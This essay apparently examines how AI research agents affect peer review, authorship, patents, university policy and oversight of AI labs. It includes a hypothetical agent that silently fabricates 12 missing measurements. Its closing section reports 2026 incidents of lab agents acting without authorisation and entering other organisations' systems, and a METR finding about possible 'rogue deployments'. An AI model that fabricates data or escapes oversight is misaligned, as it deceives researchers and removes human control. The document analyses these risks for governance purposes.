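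Because models differ so much, the venue should also stop using AI reviews when the model version changes, until it has repeated the test. AAAI avoided this problem by not updating its system during the conference. Each year, the venue should withhold AI reviews from a random sample of papers. If area chairs make the same decisions without them, and authors don't find the remaining reviews less useful, the AI reviews are giving people more to read without improving the result.

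A conference can stop using AI reviews only if it still has enough human reviewers. AAAI could have deleted every AI review overnight and continued with the human ones. A conference that had cut its human reviewers from three per paper to one would have to obtain tens of thousands of human reviews in a few weeks, or keep using a system it no longer trusted.

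## Assigning credit, responsibility and ownership

The people named on a paper get the credit and have to answer for its errors, and they or their employers usually own any rights in the result. This arrangement can fail when an AI agent supplies the main idea, because the agent can't answer for it and the law may leave its invention without an owner.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in liver scarring. The agent proposes one, with a recipe for making it. The chemist follows the recipe, finds that the compound works, and has the agent analyse the measurements and draft a paper. She may well be the paper's author and responsible if its numbers are wrong, yet have no right to patent the compound.

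### The rules on authorship

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the study's conception or design, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
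- final approval of the published version;
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The agent in the example arguably meets the first two conditions, but it can't give meaningful approval or agree to be accountable. ICMJE therefore says that journals should not accept AI as an author. The chemist made and tested the compound, so she qualifies if she also reviews the draft critically. If a robot had done the laboratory work and she had only set the goal and approved the paper, her claim to authorship would be much weaker. ICMJE says that general supervision of a research group does not make someone an author, and presumably supervising software doesn't either. The paper might then have no eligible author.

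In January, ICMJE (2026) announced an update that expanded its guidance on AI. Authors must explain in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI. They should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data or figures in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that journals may treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct in some circumstances.

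The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, also rules out AI authors. COPE (2023) adds the legal reason that an AI tool cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE's newer retraction guidelines recommend retracting papers that conceal AI involvement or whose authorship nobody can verify, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

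### The argument from accountability

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) give the fullest recent defence of these rules in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, published online in *Frontiers in Genetics* in September. They distinguish between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate causes the damage, but we blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise and can understand that duty. On their view, an AI agent is like the child because it can produce a false result but doesn't understand moral duties and has no inner motivation to fulfil them. They also refuse to call agents "scientists", because science depends on people who share certain values and can be trusted to keep to them.

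Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent, and they leave open the possibility that a future machine will be one. The case against AI authorship doesn't depend on the answer, because a journal cannot make an AI agent bear the consequences of an error when the operator can simply replace it.

A more difficult objection is that human authors don't meet the standard of accountability either. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many medical papers combine the work of specialists who cannot judge one another's contributions. Sometimes nobody, including the lead author, can vouch for the whole paper. Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, which might make some AI systems authors. They could enforce it strictly and move many current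 authors to a lesser category. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own contribution.

Resnik and colleagues cite Levy and reply that someone must be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or a medical product is based on a flawed analysis. That is a good reason to keep requiring accountability, but it doesn't show that every author must answer for everything. Levy's third option, that each author answers for their own part, seems the best of the three. Large teams already work this way, and it still excludes AI from authorship because AI can't answer even for its own part.

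Resnik and colleagues give human authors three duties:

- **Oversight.** Researchers should treat an agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes, and stay involved at each important decision.
- **Disclosure.** The paper should state exactly what the agent did, such as designing or running an experiment, and give the system's name, version and training data. Most users can't supply the last item, because the leading developers don't publish it.
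- **Accountability after publication.** Authors should answer questions, share data and code, correct errors, and respond to any allegation of misconduct, including one about something the agent did.

### When nobody could have checked the work

These duties assume that a person can oversee the agent. The psychology agents that ran studies on Prolific took about 17 hours per paper, so one such system running continuously could write about 500 papers a year. If a careful check takes 40 hours, someone checking full time could check about 45 a year. Anyone who signed all 500 would be accountable in name only, like the laboratory approver who has 20 seconds for each experiment.

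Resnik and colleagues discuss a related objection, that some papers will have no eligible human author. They answer that people should contribute more from the start, or at least add something of value later, such as by auditing the data or repeating the experiment. They accept that this will slow research down. They also concede that when agents act on their own, researchers may not know all the decisions behind a result, but say that a person should take responsibility anyway.

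When someone takes responsibility for a paper without knowledge of the work, readers still know whom to contact, and the signer's reputation gives them a reason to refuse to sign. But the signature doesn't make the result more reliable, and the signer can't explain the result if someone questions it. Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship* describes authorship as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence. Someone who never examined the evidence cannot do that. The ICMJE's wording helps little here, because it asks authors to ensure that questions are investigated, and Levy notes that a research coordinator who took no part in the study could do that.

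Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee and take responsibility for AI-assisted work. Their essay warns of a "responsibility gap" in which no one is clearly accountable for harm, according to The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*. A guarantor could help if they have enough time and the power to stop a paper, but if they have to approve ten papers a week, the role would only give the rest of the team someone to blame.

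The objection therefore holds against a general promise to be accountable, but not against a specific one. Journals could ask each author to name the parts they checked and explain how. If nobody has checked a part, the paper should say so, and the editor can decide whether the result is still worth publishing. An author's signature would not be enough for a dataset that no one has opened, for example. For a proof verified in Lean, a person would only have to vouch that the formal statement matches the claim.

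### Recording what the AI did

Current disclosures of AI use are too vague for assigning credit and responsibility. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* classified the AI-use statements of 160 papers. In 61 papers, AI only helped with tasks such as writing, literature searches and formatting, while in 24 it did research work largely on its own. Some statements were hard to classify, such as "assist with writing this paper", which might mean correcting the grammar or producing the whole study.

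Several proposals would replace free-text descriptions of AI's contribution with standard categories. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper at ICML 2026, sorts AI contributions into tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer, and rejects AI authorship at every level. A single label for a whole paper would hide how much an agent's autonomy varies from step to step. infoDOCKET's *GAIDeT* (2025) describes the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, a task-by-task checklist. Authors record the research stage and what they delegated to AI, and a person remains responsible.

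*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) adds the most useful requirement, that standards should specify which human is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. It also calls for reporting the exact model version, date of use, instructions and settings. Some journals already ask for much of this technical detail. The policy in *AI and authorship*, for example, covers "analytic agents" and requires the tool, version, provider, dates and tasks.

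Journals could build on the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), which many of them already use. Its 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, software and formal analysis, show what each person did without deciding who counts as an author. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the 2024 research papers with full text in the Dimensions database used CRediT. The roles have not changed since 2015. Hosseini and colleagues, several of whom help to run CRediT, say that it needs updating, partly because of AI, but that the resources for a revision are lacking and too many new roles would make it harder to use.

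An extension could leave the 14 roles alone and add two fields to each, for what an agent did and who checked it. The chemist's paper might then include the following:

| CRediT role | What people did | What the agent did | Who checked the agent's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conceptualisation** | Chose the enzyme | Proposed the compound | The chemist, against databases of known compounds |
| **Methodology** | Designed the test | Proposed the recipe | The chemist, by following it |
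| **Investigation** | Made and tested the compound | Nothing | Not needed |
| **Formal analysis** | Nothing | Calculated the compound's potency | A statistician, from the instrument's files |
| **Writing – original draft** | Nothing | Wrote the draft | The chemist, claim by claim |

A reader can see that the agent had the central idea and that a person made the measurements. The provenance record would contain the evidence for each entry. Publishers would have to store the new fields as data. Many still collect CRediT roles only as a paragraph at the end of the manuscript, which databases can't easily use. Crossref, which distributes publication records to other databases, announced in 2024 that it would start including CRediT roles.

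Another proposal is to give each agent an identifying number. *AICID* (2026) points to Project Rachel, in which an AI entity published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and was invited to review a manuscript. Bibliographic databases can't reliably distinguish such an entity from a person. An identifier would let them filter its papers and find the operator responsible when something goes wrong. Resnik and colleagues want a similar number for quality control, like the serial number on a microscope, so that researchers can check whether one agent keeps making the same kind of error.

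Resnik and colleagues also ask when an agent that developers keep updating becomes a different agent. For quality control, it is safest to issue a new number whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Operators who want to pass their agents off as people won't register them, so the numbers will help most with mistakes made by honest users.

### When an agent invents data

Suppose the chemist's experiment should have produced 400 measurements, but the instrument failed and recorded only 388. The agent fills in the other 12 with plausible numbers and doesn't tell the chemist, who publishes the results without noticing.

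In the United States, research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them, which is what happened here. But under the federal rule for NIH-funded research, a finding of misconduct also requires that someone departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution has to show that this is more likely than not. Honest error doesn't count. The accused must be a person, so a finding would depend on what the chemist did and knew.

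She didn't act intentionally, since she never aimed to invent data, or knowingly, since she didn't know it was invented, so the remaining question is whether she was reckless. The government's 2024 revision of the rule defines recklessness as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". If she never looked at the data, she has a weak defence, because AI systems are widely known to make things up, and she may have signed a journal's form that says so. Resnik and colleagues regard using AI for research without reviewing its output as reckless.

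If the researcher did compare 20 randomly chosen measurements with the instrument's files and found nothing wrong, she was at worst negligent, which is not enough for misconduct. Her check shows that she was not indifferent to the risk, even though it had only about a 46% chance of exposing at least one invented value. Comparing 100 measurements would have raised that chance to about 97%. Counting the files would have revealed that 12 were missing. Universities could make this kind of check standard practice, and skipping it would then be much better evidence of recklessness.

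If she later discovered the invented values, citing the result in her next grant application would be knowing misconduct.

Resnik and colleagues accept that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented, and they call for clearer guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness. They also note that we don't usually hold senior researchers fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. The comparison is limited because a university can investigate and dismiss a student, but when an agent is at fault, the university can only investigate its user.

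It would be a mistake to find researchers guilty of misconduct whenever their AI agents fabricate something, because careful researchers would have a strong reason to keep quiet about errors they found. Journals can correct or retract a paper whether or not anyone is guilty, and authors should have to help in every case.

### Whether a machine can be an inventor

People argued about who owns a computer's output long before chatbots existed. *Scientific Muse and Misuse* (2025) notes that the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson set out the options in the 1980s, including the user, the program's developer and the computer itself. In patent law, courts have firmly rejected the last option.

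The test cases came from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who said that his AI system DABUS had invented a food container and an emergency light. He named DABUS as the only inventor and claimed the patents on the grounds that he owned DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which means a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under the British statute in December 2023. It added that owning a machine does not give someone the right to patent what the machine produces.

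Neither court held that an invention made with AI is unpatentable. The American court expressly left that question open, and the British judges remarked that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Since then the practical question has been how much a person has to contribute.

The US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. The earlier guidance used a test for joint inventors, under which a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention. The office now says that this test applies only between people, because AI can't be a joint inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. It applies the ordinary standard of conception, which requires a person to have formed in their mind a "definite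 and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".

### Who owns the chemist's compound

To conceive a chemical compound, a person has to know its structure and a workable way of making it. The agent supplied both before the chemist went into the laboratory, and she only confirmed that the compound worked. In a 1994 case about the HIV drug AZT, the Federal Circuit decided that government scientists whose tests had shown the drug's promise were not joint inventors of most of the patents, because a company's researchers had already conceived the treatment. By that reasoning, the chemist did not invent the compound. Since the agent can't be an inventor either, nobody could validly patent it.

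Her lawyer could reply that the AZT case involved two groups of people, whereas if AI is just a tool, no one had the idea before she did. On this argument, the idea became complete in her mind when she read and understood the agent's output. The 2025 guidance gives the argument some support, since a tool such as a microscope does not conceive what it reveals. But until the courts decide, she would be taking a serious risk by relying on this argument, because conception has normally meant producing an idea rather than receiving a finished one.

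A small change in the facts would make her position much safer. If she had replaced part of the molecule because she expected the liver to break it down, she would have conceived the modified compound. If the agent's recipe had failed and she had devised another, she could claim at least the new process. If she had found that the compound also treats a different disease, she could claim that use.

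Patent examiners generally accept the inventors whom an application names. But naming the wrong inventor can invalidate a patent, so a competitor later accused of infringement may ask to see the agent's logs. The contributor table above would be awkward evidence for the patent holder, because it lists the agent as having proposed the compound. Companies therefore have a reason to praise their agents in press releases but play down the agents' role in patent applications. A record written during the work would make it much harder to give such conflicting accounts.

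If the chemist has a valid patent, her employer will usually own it under her contract or by law. If she doesn't, the employer can keep the recipe secret. It could also rely on the exclusive period that regulators give new drugs, patented or not. In the United States, this period blocks applications for generic copies for five years after the drug is approved, which may be too short to recover the cost of large clinical trials.

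### What mass disclosure could do to patents

Agents may also make it harder for people to patent their own inventions. A patent has to cover something new, and almost any earlier public description of an invention can prevent a patent on it. Suppose a company has its agents publish a million compounds, each with a recipe. In the United States, such a publication blocks a later patent on a compound if a skilled chemist could make the compound from it, even if nobody has shown that the compound is useful. A team that later found that one of these compounds cured a disease couldn't patent the compound itself. It could patent the compound's use as a treatment, but competitors can often get around such patents more easily.

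A published recipe for a compound won't block a patent on it if the recipe doesn't work, but US examiners presume that it works until the applicant shows otherwise, so the human inventor would have to test it. A publication must also be reasonably easy to find to block a patent. Patent offices could use this rule to exclude huge files that nobody can search, although AI search tools will leave fewer files unsearchable.

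An invention must also not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If ordinary chemists routinely use agents, a court might reasonably ask what such a chemist could find with an agent's help. As agents improved, more inventions would fail the test, including those that people made without AI. The US Patent Office asked for public comments on both problems in 2024. Weaker patents would stop companies from claiming trivial variants, but they would do the most harm in fields such as medicine, where proposing an invention takes little effort and testing it costs a great deal of money.

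### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

People can also lose credit for their ideas when an AI system arrives at the same result. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its biologists had told the model to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the best-known gene-editing tools, but nobody yet knows what it does.

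Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published, but it had shared key findings with Claude while using it for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre says he is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

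NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Independent discovery is plausible, because the gene sequences were in databases and earlier research had already identified the enzyme. But outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's denial, because the agents' logs would show how they searched, not what the model had learned in training. A better test would be to repeat the search several times with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first mentioned the pattern to Claude. If the older model also found the pattern, Claude could have found it without the group's help. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the older model might just be less capable.

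Even if Anthropic is entirely right, Mestre's group has probably lost credit for the work, because scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and a company with 950 agents can search and announce faster than a university group can finish a paper. The group might lose patent rights too. In Europe, Anthropic's announcement would normally block a later patent on anything it disclosed. American law makes an exception if whoever disclosed the information got it from the inventor, but Mestre would have to prove that the information had passed through the model. OpenAI faced similar questions over a famous mathematics problem, when a leading mathematician said that he had been using the company's AI to work on it.

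Researchers can partly protect themselves by posting a short preprint early, or by depositing a dated fingerprint of an unpublished result with an outside registry, as with provenance records. They can also use AI services whose contracts forbid training on their data, and keep a record of what they shared. None of this would stop a company from reaching the same result independently, but a dated record would give the researchers a solid claim to shared credit. AI companies that announce discoveries could let an independent auditor check whether users had discussed the same finding with the model beforehand, and whether any of those conversations had entered its training data.

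## Changing university rules, training and appointments

A university sets rules for its researchers, trains doctoral students, and chooses whom to appoint and promote. It also pays for much of its researchers' computing and investigates alleged misconduct. These jobs all get harder when an AI agent does a large share of the research.

### Research rules

In Britain, university guidance on AI is mostly about teaching. *Review and Analysis of UK Institutional Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use* (Uttley, 2026) examined the public documents of 44 universities. Only 12 had a policy or guidance specifically for research, while 27 had guidance focused on education and assessment. Few documents covered entry-level research posts or early careers. Some universities may have internal policies that Uttley couldn't see.

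A rule about "using AI" is hard to apply to an agent, which may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction. Robert Morris University (2026), in Pennsylvania, therefore defines agents in its policy as systems that pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention, plan their own steps, use tools and correct their own output.

Under the University of Oxford's *Policy for using generative AI in research*, updated in September 2026, researchers should declare any substantive use of a generative AI tool, such as forming hypotheses or analysing data. They can do so by giving the tool's name, version, date of use and effect on the research. Staff and students can build agents within the tools that Oxford provides, but should get formal approval before sharing one widely across the university. Basing approval on how widely an agent is shared makes sense for office work, but a research agent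 with a single user could still order chemicals or recruit participants, so approval should also depend on what the agent can do. Oxford doesn't expect people to declare AI features inside existing software, and this exception will cover more uses as companies build agents into ordinary programs.

Oxford reviews its policy every term. The Texas A&M University System revised its regulation *Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2026) in July and scheduled the next review for July 2031. The system can presumably act sooner, but five years is a very long interval for this subject, given that ChatGPT did not exist five years before the July revision.

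### Computing budgets and misconduct

Oxford gives all staff and students free access to ChatGPT Edu. A chatbot licence has a predictable price, but the cost of an agent grows with the work it does. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each of their agents $3,000 of model usage for one research question. If 20 doctoral students each ran one such project a month and spent the full $3,000, their department would owe $720,000 a year. Most departments would have to ration agent use. A fixed allowance for each student would make this fairer, because students whose supervisors have large grants would otherwise get the most practice.

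Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* say that credible allegations of misconduct involving AI tools should go to the university's Office of Research Compliance. The guidelines quote the National Science Foundation's policy that people can commit misconduct through AI tools as well as directly. Investigators can't usefully interview an agent, so they need its logs. A register of agents and their users would also help the integrity office find other projects that a faulty agent had worked on.

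### What students learn from routine work

Doctoral students learn largely by apprenticeship, and much of their early work is routine. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that AI will take over literature reviews, data cleaning and basic analysis. Students learn to recognise bad results by doing these tasks, for example by seeing what a mislabelled column does to a graph. A student who has only read agents' finished analyses is less likely to suspect a problem like the overlap between test and training data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper.

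In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI differs from calculators and statistical software, which raised similar fears but didn't stop scientists from learning to reason about numbers. They say a calculator automates one narrow step, whereas generative AI can do the writing, analysis and hypothesis-forming that make up a doctorate. This seems right, but it doesn't show that students need to practise every one of those tasks by hand.

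How students use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments by Lehmann and others in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, the two groups learned about equally well. Among those with the model, people who had it write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while people who asked it for explanations understood more.

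The University of York's *Responsible AI Use in Research* comes with separate guidance for postgraduate research programmes, which is sensible because a shortcut that suits a professor may harm a student. Castellacci and colleagues suggest that doctoral programmes specify which tasks students may delegate to AI at each stage. Students would outline the logic of their code before producing a working version, submit annotated logs of their AI use, and take seminars on evaluating AI output.

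An agent can also write the outline and annotate the log, so a department could test students more reliably by giving them an agent's analysis with a planted error and an hour to find it without AI. Repeating the test each year with new material would also show whether its students' judgement was improving.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to a community when AI gives people such good advice that they learn less. Their answer is a mathematical model of decision-makers in general, such as doctors and investors. It contains no measurements of researchers, and the February 2026 working paper had not been through peer review. The model makes five main assumptions:

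1. Good decisions require general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to understand the disease as well as the patient's symptoms, and the symptoms alone are no use.
2. Learning takes effort and produces both kinds of knowledge at once. Someone who works through a difficult case also adds slightly to what everybody knows.
3. Each person's addition is tiny and mainly benefits others, so people ignore it when they decide how much effort to make.
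4. The world changes, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it.
5. AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

People in the model learn in order to handle their own cases. When AI handles those cases well, they gain less from extra effort, so they put less into learning. Each person is better off at first, but the community adds less to its general knowledge.

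Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of people's estimates. If L is the community's total learning in one period and c is the amount by which the world changes, then:

1 ÷ (next period's X) = 1 ÷ (X + L) + c

Suppose c is 0.1 and general knowledge, X, is 5. The community then needs learning, L, to be 5 to keep X steady. If L halves permanently, X falls to about 3.9 and stays there, so the community knows less but its knowledge doesn't collapse. A collapse can happen only if losing general knowledge also discourages learning. In the model it does, because the details of a case are less useful to someone who doesn't understand the disease, so L keeps falling as X falls.

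Whether the decline continues to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%. Below that value, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but even a small remaining stock will grow back to a stable level. Above it, a community loses all its general knowledge if it starts with too little, or if AI advice is accurate enough, however much it starts with. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off in the long run, while very accurate AI leaves them worse off.

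In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps. Minimum training requirements also help because they stop effort from falling too far, and Acemoglu and colleagues give compulsory years of medical training as an example. Universities can do both. The third remedy is to make AI less accurate on purpose. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this politically infeasible. It would be hard for one university to do alone, since researchers given deliberately poor tools would have a good reason to leave.

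### How well the model fits research

The fifth assumption fits research poorly, because OpenAI's verified proofs are general knowledge produced by an AI model. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates new knowledge by itself, some general knowledge remains after a collapse. People still learn less than they would have, unless AI can replace human learning completely.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. University supervisors spend decades passing on what they know, which could slow the loss but also hide it until they retire. Ide (2025), whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, models that kind of teaching inside firms and finds that automating entry-level tasks can reduce long-run growth because novices no longer learn from experts.

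Measurements support parts of the argument. Kallel and El Louadi report that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Programmers may still be doing the same reasoning in private chats, where it helps fewer people. In a small study of essay writing, people who used a language model showed weaker connectivity in brain recordings, and most couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. Neuroscientists dispute what those recordings mean, and writing an essay is a poor proxy for several years of doctoral work.

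Neither study measures the elasticity that a collapse depends on. A university could estimate it by giving more capable agents to a random half of its volunteers for a term, recording how long everyone spends learning, and testing them all without AI at the end.

Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports critics' fear that AI systems will displace the next generation of researchers. Sakana AI's answer was that scientists will "move up the food chain", but people normally reach senior jobs through junior ones, so this offers little to someone looking for a first post. Universities could publish the number of doctoral places and junior research posts in each field every year to show whether they are shrinking fastest in the fields where AI agents do the most work.

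### Why paper counts tell committees less

The largest estimate of AI's effect on careers comes from Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million natural science papers. According to Castellacci and colleagues, researchers doing AI-augmented work published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. The range of topics shrank by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. Kusumegi and colleagues tested chatbot use more cautiously and found increases of only 7% to 25%.

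Even a modest increase in output matters to an appointments committee, because the candidates it compares may have similar records. Suppose one candidate writes four papers a year without AI, and another would write two but uses agents that triple her output to six. A committee that counts papers will choose the second. But the university can supply agents to anyone it appoints, and if they triple the first candidate's output too, he will write 12 papers a year. The first candidate may therefore be the better choice even for a university that simply wants whoever will produce more knowledge.

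An appointments committee can't easily correct for AI use, because few people disclose it. Castellacci and colleagues cite figures showing that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and that disclosure lowers readers' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. A candidate who is open about using agents may therefore lose to one who uses them without saying so. Funders that judge applicants on their track records have the same problem.

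The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline*, approved in June 2026, includes guidance on using AI in hiring and on AI agents. But rules on using AI don't determine what a committee should value in a candidate.

### What committees could reward instead

Jimenez and colleagues want career progression to depend on depth, reproducibility and interpretive insight, not on the number of publications. Chesterman and Loy similarly favour robustness, replication and substantive contributions. They also point to narrative CVs, in which researchers explain why their work matters. Universities could give credit for checking other people's results too, since agents are making that work more necessary. Candidates could game all of these:

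| Criterion | How a candidate could game it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Reproducibility** | Publish safe, trivial results, or ask friends to repeat them | The committee chooses the result and who repeats it |
| **Depth** | Combine several small papers into one long one, or have an agent exaggerate its importance | Outside specialists read the work and question the candidate in person |
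| **Checking others' work** | Have agents produce hundreds of petty criticisms, or trade favourable checks | Count only checks that an independent editor has confirmed, including those that found no error |
| **Narrative CV** | Have an agent write it | Ask the candidate to explain the choices behind the work without notes |

Reproducibility is the easiest criterion to test, at least for research that runs on a computer, but it doesn't show that a result was worth having. It also disadvantages researchers whose experiments take years to repeat. Depth is closer to what universities want, but it is harder to judge, and a hurried committee may fall back on the journal's prestige. Credit for checking would work best as a supplement, because AI agents can do so much of the checking.

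Limiting how many works candidates may submit would remove most of the advantage of producing a large number. If each candidate submitted five works, and two specialists each spent three hours on every work, 100 candidates would require 3,000 hours of reading, or nearly a year's work for two people. This would cost more than counting publications, but little compared with employing the wrong person for 30 years. AI agents could still improve the five works, so the committee would need to interview candidates about them.

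### Whether agents widen access

Stricter rules could hurt the people who gain most from AI. A researcher who writes English as a second language can save on proofreading, and a small group can attempt projects that used to need a programmer and a statistician. Chesterman and Loy add that self-driving laboratories may eventually let small groups run experiments on a scale that once required a major research centre. If every use of an agent needed a committee's approval, large universities with compliance staff would cope more easily than small ones.

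The results of adopting AI have so far been unequal. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 230,000 articles in which authors from the Global South adopted AI writing tools more aggressively, while Western authors continued to receive more citations. Scientists also tend to use much weaker models than developers are building. The median model that scientists adopted was 1.8 times smaller than the median new model in 2019 and 26 times smaller in 2024. Researchers who used larger models published in higher-impact venues, though they may also have had more money and better-known colleagues.

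Cheap AI tools remove some barriers, but research takes more than good writing and working code. A small group that uses an AI agent because it has no statistician has nobody to notice when the statistics are wrong. Universities could share statisticians and other specialists as well as computing. Chesterman and Loy give the example of Masakhane, a network of researchers who work together to build tools for African languages without the resources of a large company.

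### Universities as judges of knowledge

Chesterman and Loy also argue that universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier of AI, where companies produced 90% of notable models in 2024 and have computing power that no university can match. They define academic authority as the capacity to produce, evaluate and validate knowledge independently of political or commercial power. Universities can keep this authority by judging which research is good, curating records of where data and results came from, and acting as a counterweight to private interests, for example by auditing the models that scientists use.

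The reaction to OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts supports this. People wanted university mathematicians, who had no part in producing the results, to tell them whether the proofs were right and whether they mattered.

But judging research requires access, and Chesterman and Loy acknowledge that academics often can't inspect or reproduce proprietary models. They suggest shared public computing and alliances between universities. More computing would help academics run their own experiments, but it wouldn't give them access to a company's training data. Independence is also difficult, because a university that relies on OpenAI for its staff's everyday tools, as Oxford partly does, may find it awkward to publish a damning audit of OpenAI.

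Another weakness is that universities, by Chesterman and Loy's account, have drifted for years towards counting papers and citations, so they would have to change their habits before offering to judge everyone else's work. Other institutions can also judge some of that work, and software can already verify formal proofs in mathematics.

The argument also depends on a supply of people who can judge research. Kevin Buzzard could look through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts and say which ones mattered because he has spent decades doing mathematics. Universities don't yet know whether students who hand their routine work to agents from the start will be able to do the same.

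## Overseeing AI companies that automate their own research

A company that uses AI agents to build its next model can avoid nearly all the scrutiny described so far. It funds its own research, usually keeps the results secret, and seldom needs human participants or biological material, so funders, review committees and journals rarely see the work.

The results of automated AI research feed back into the research, because an agent that helps train a better model becomes a better agent once it runs on that model. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system develops its own successor without people. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The fifth model would take about five months, and an overseer who visited once a year would miss some models. Nobody knows whether gains will compound like this,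 since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Staff at these companies already supervise more work than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for staff in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge.

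In several incidents in 2026, AI companies' agents did things they were not authorised to do during tests and training, and some got into other organisations' systems. The companies responded by tightening their controls. OpenAI, for example, paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

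In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had succeeded. By "research intern" it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI gives no pass mark for either goal, so outsiders can't check whether it has met them.

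Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents. The median researcher used them modestly in January, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of model time a day at public prices. By then, the research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were also running more experiments each, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown as well.

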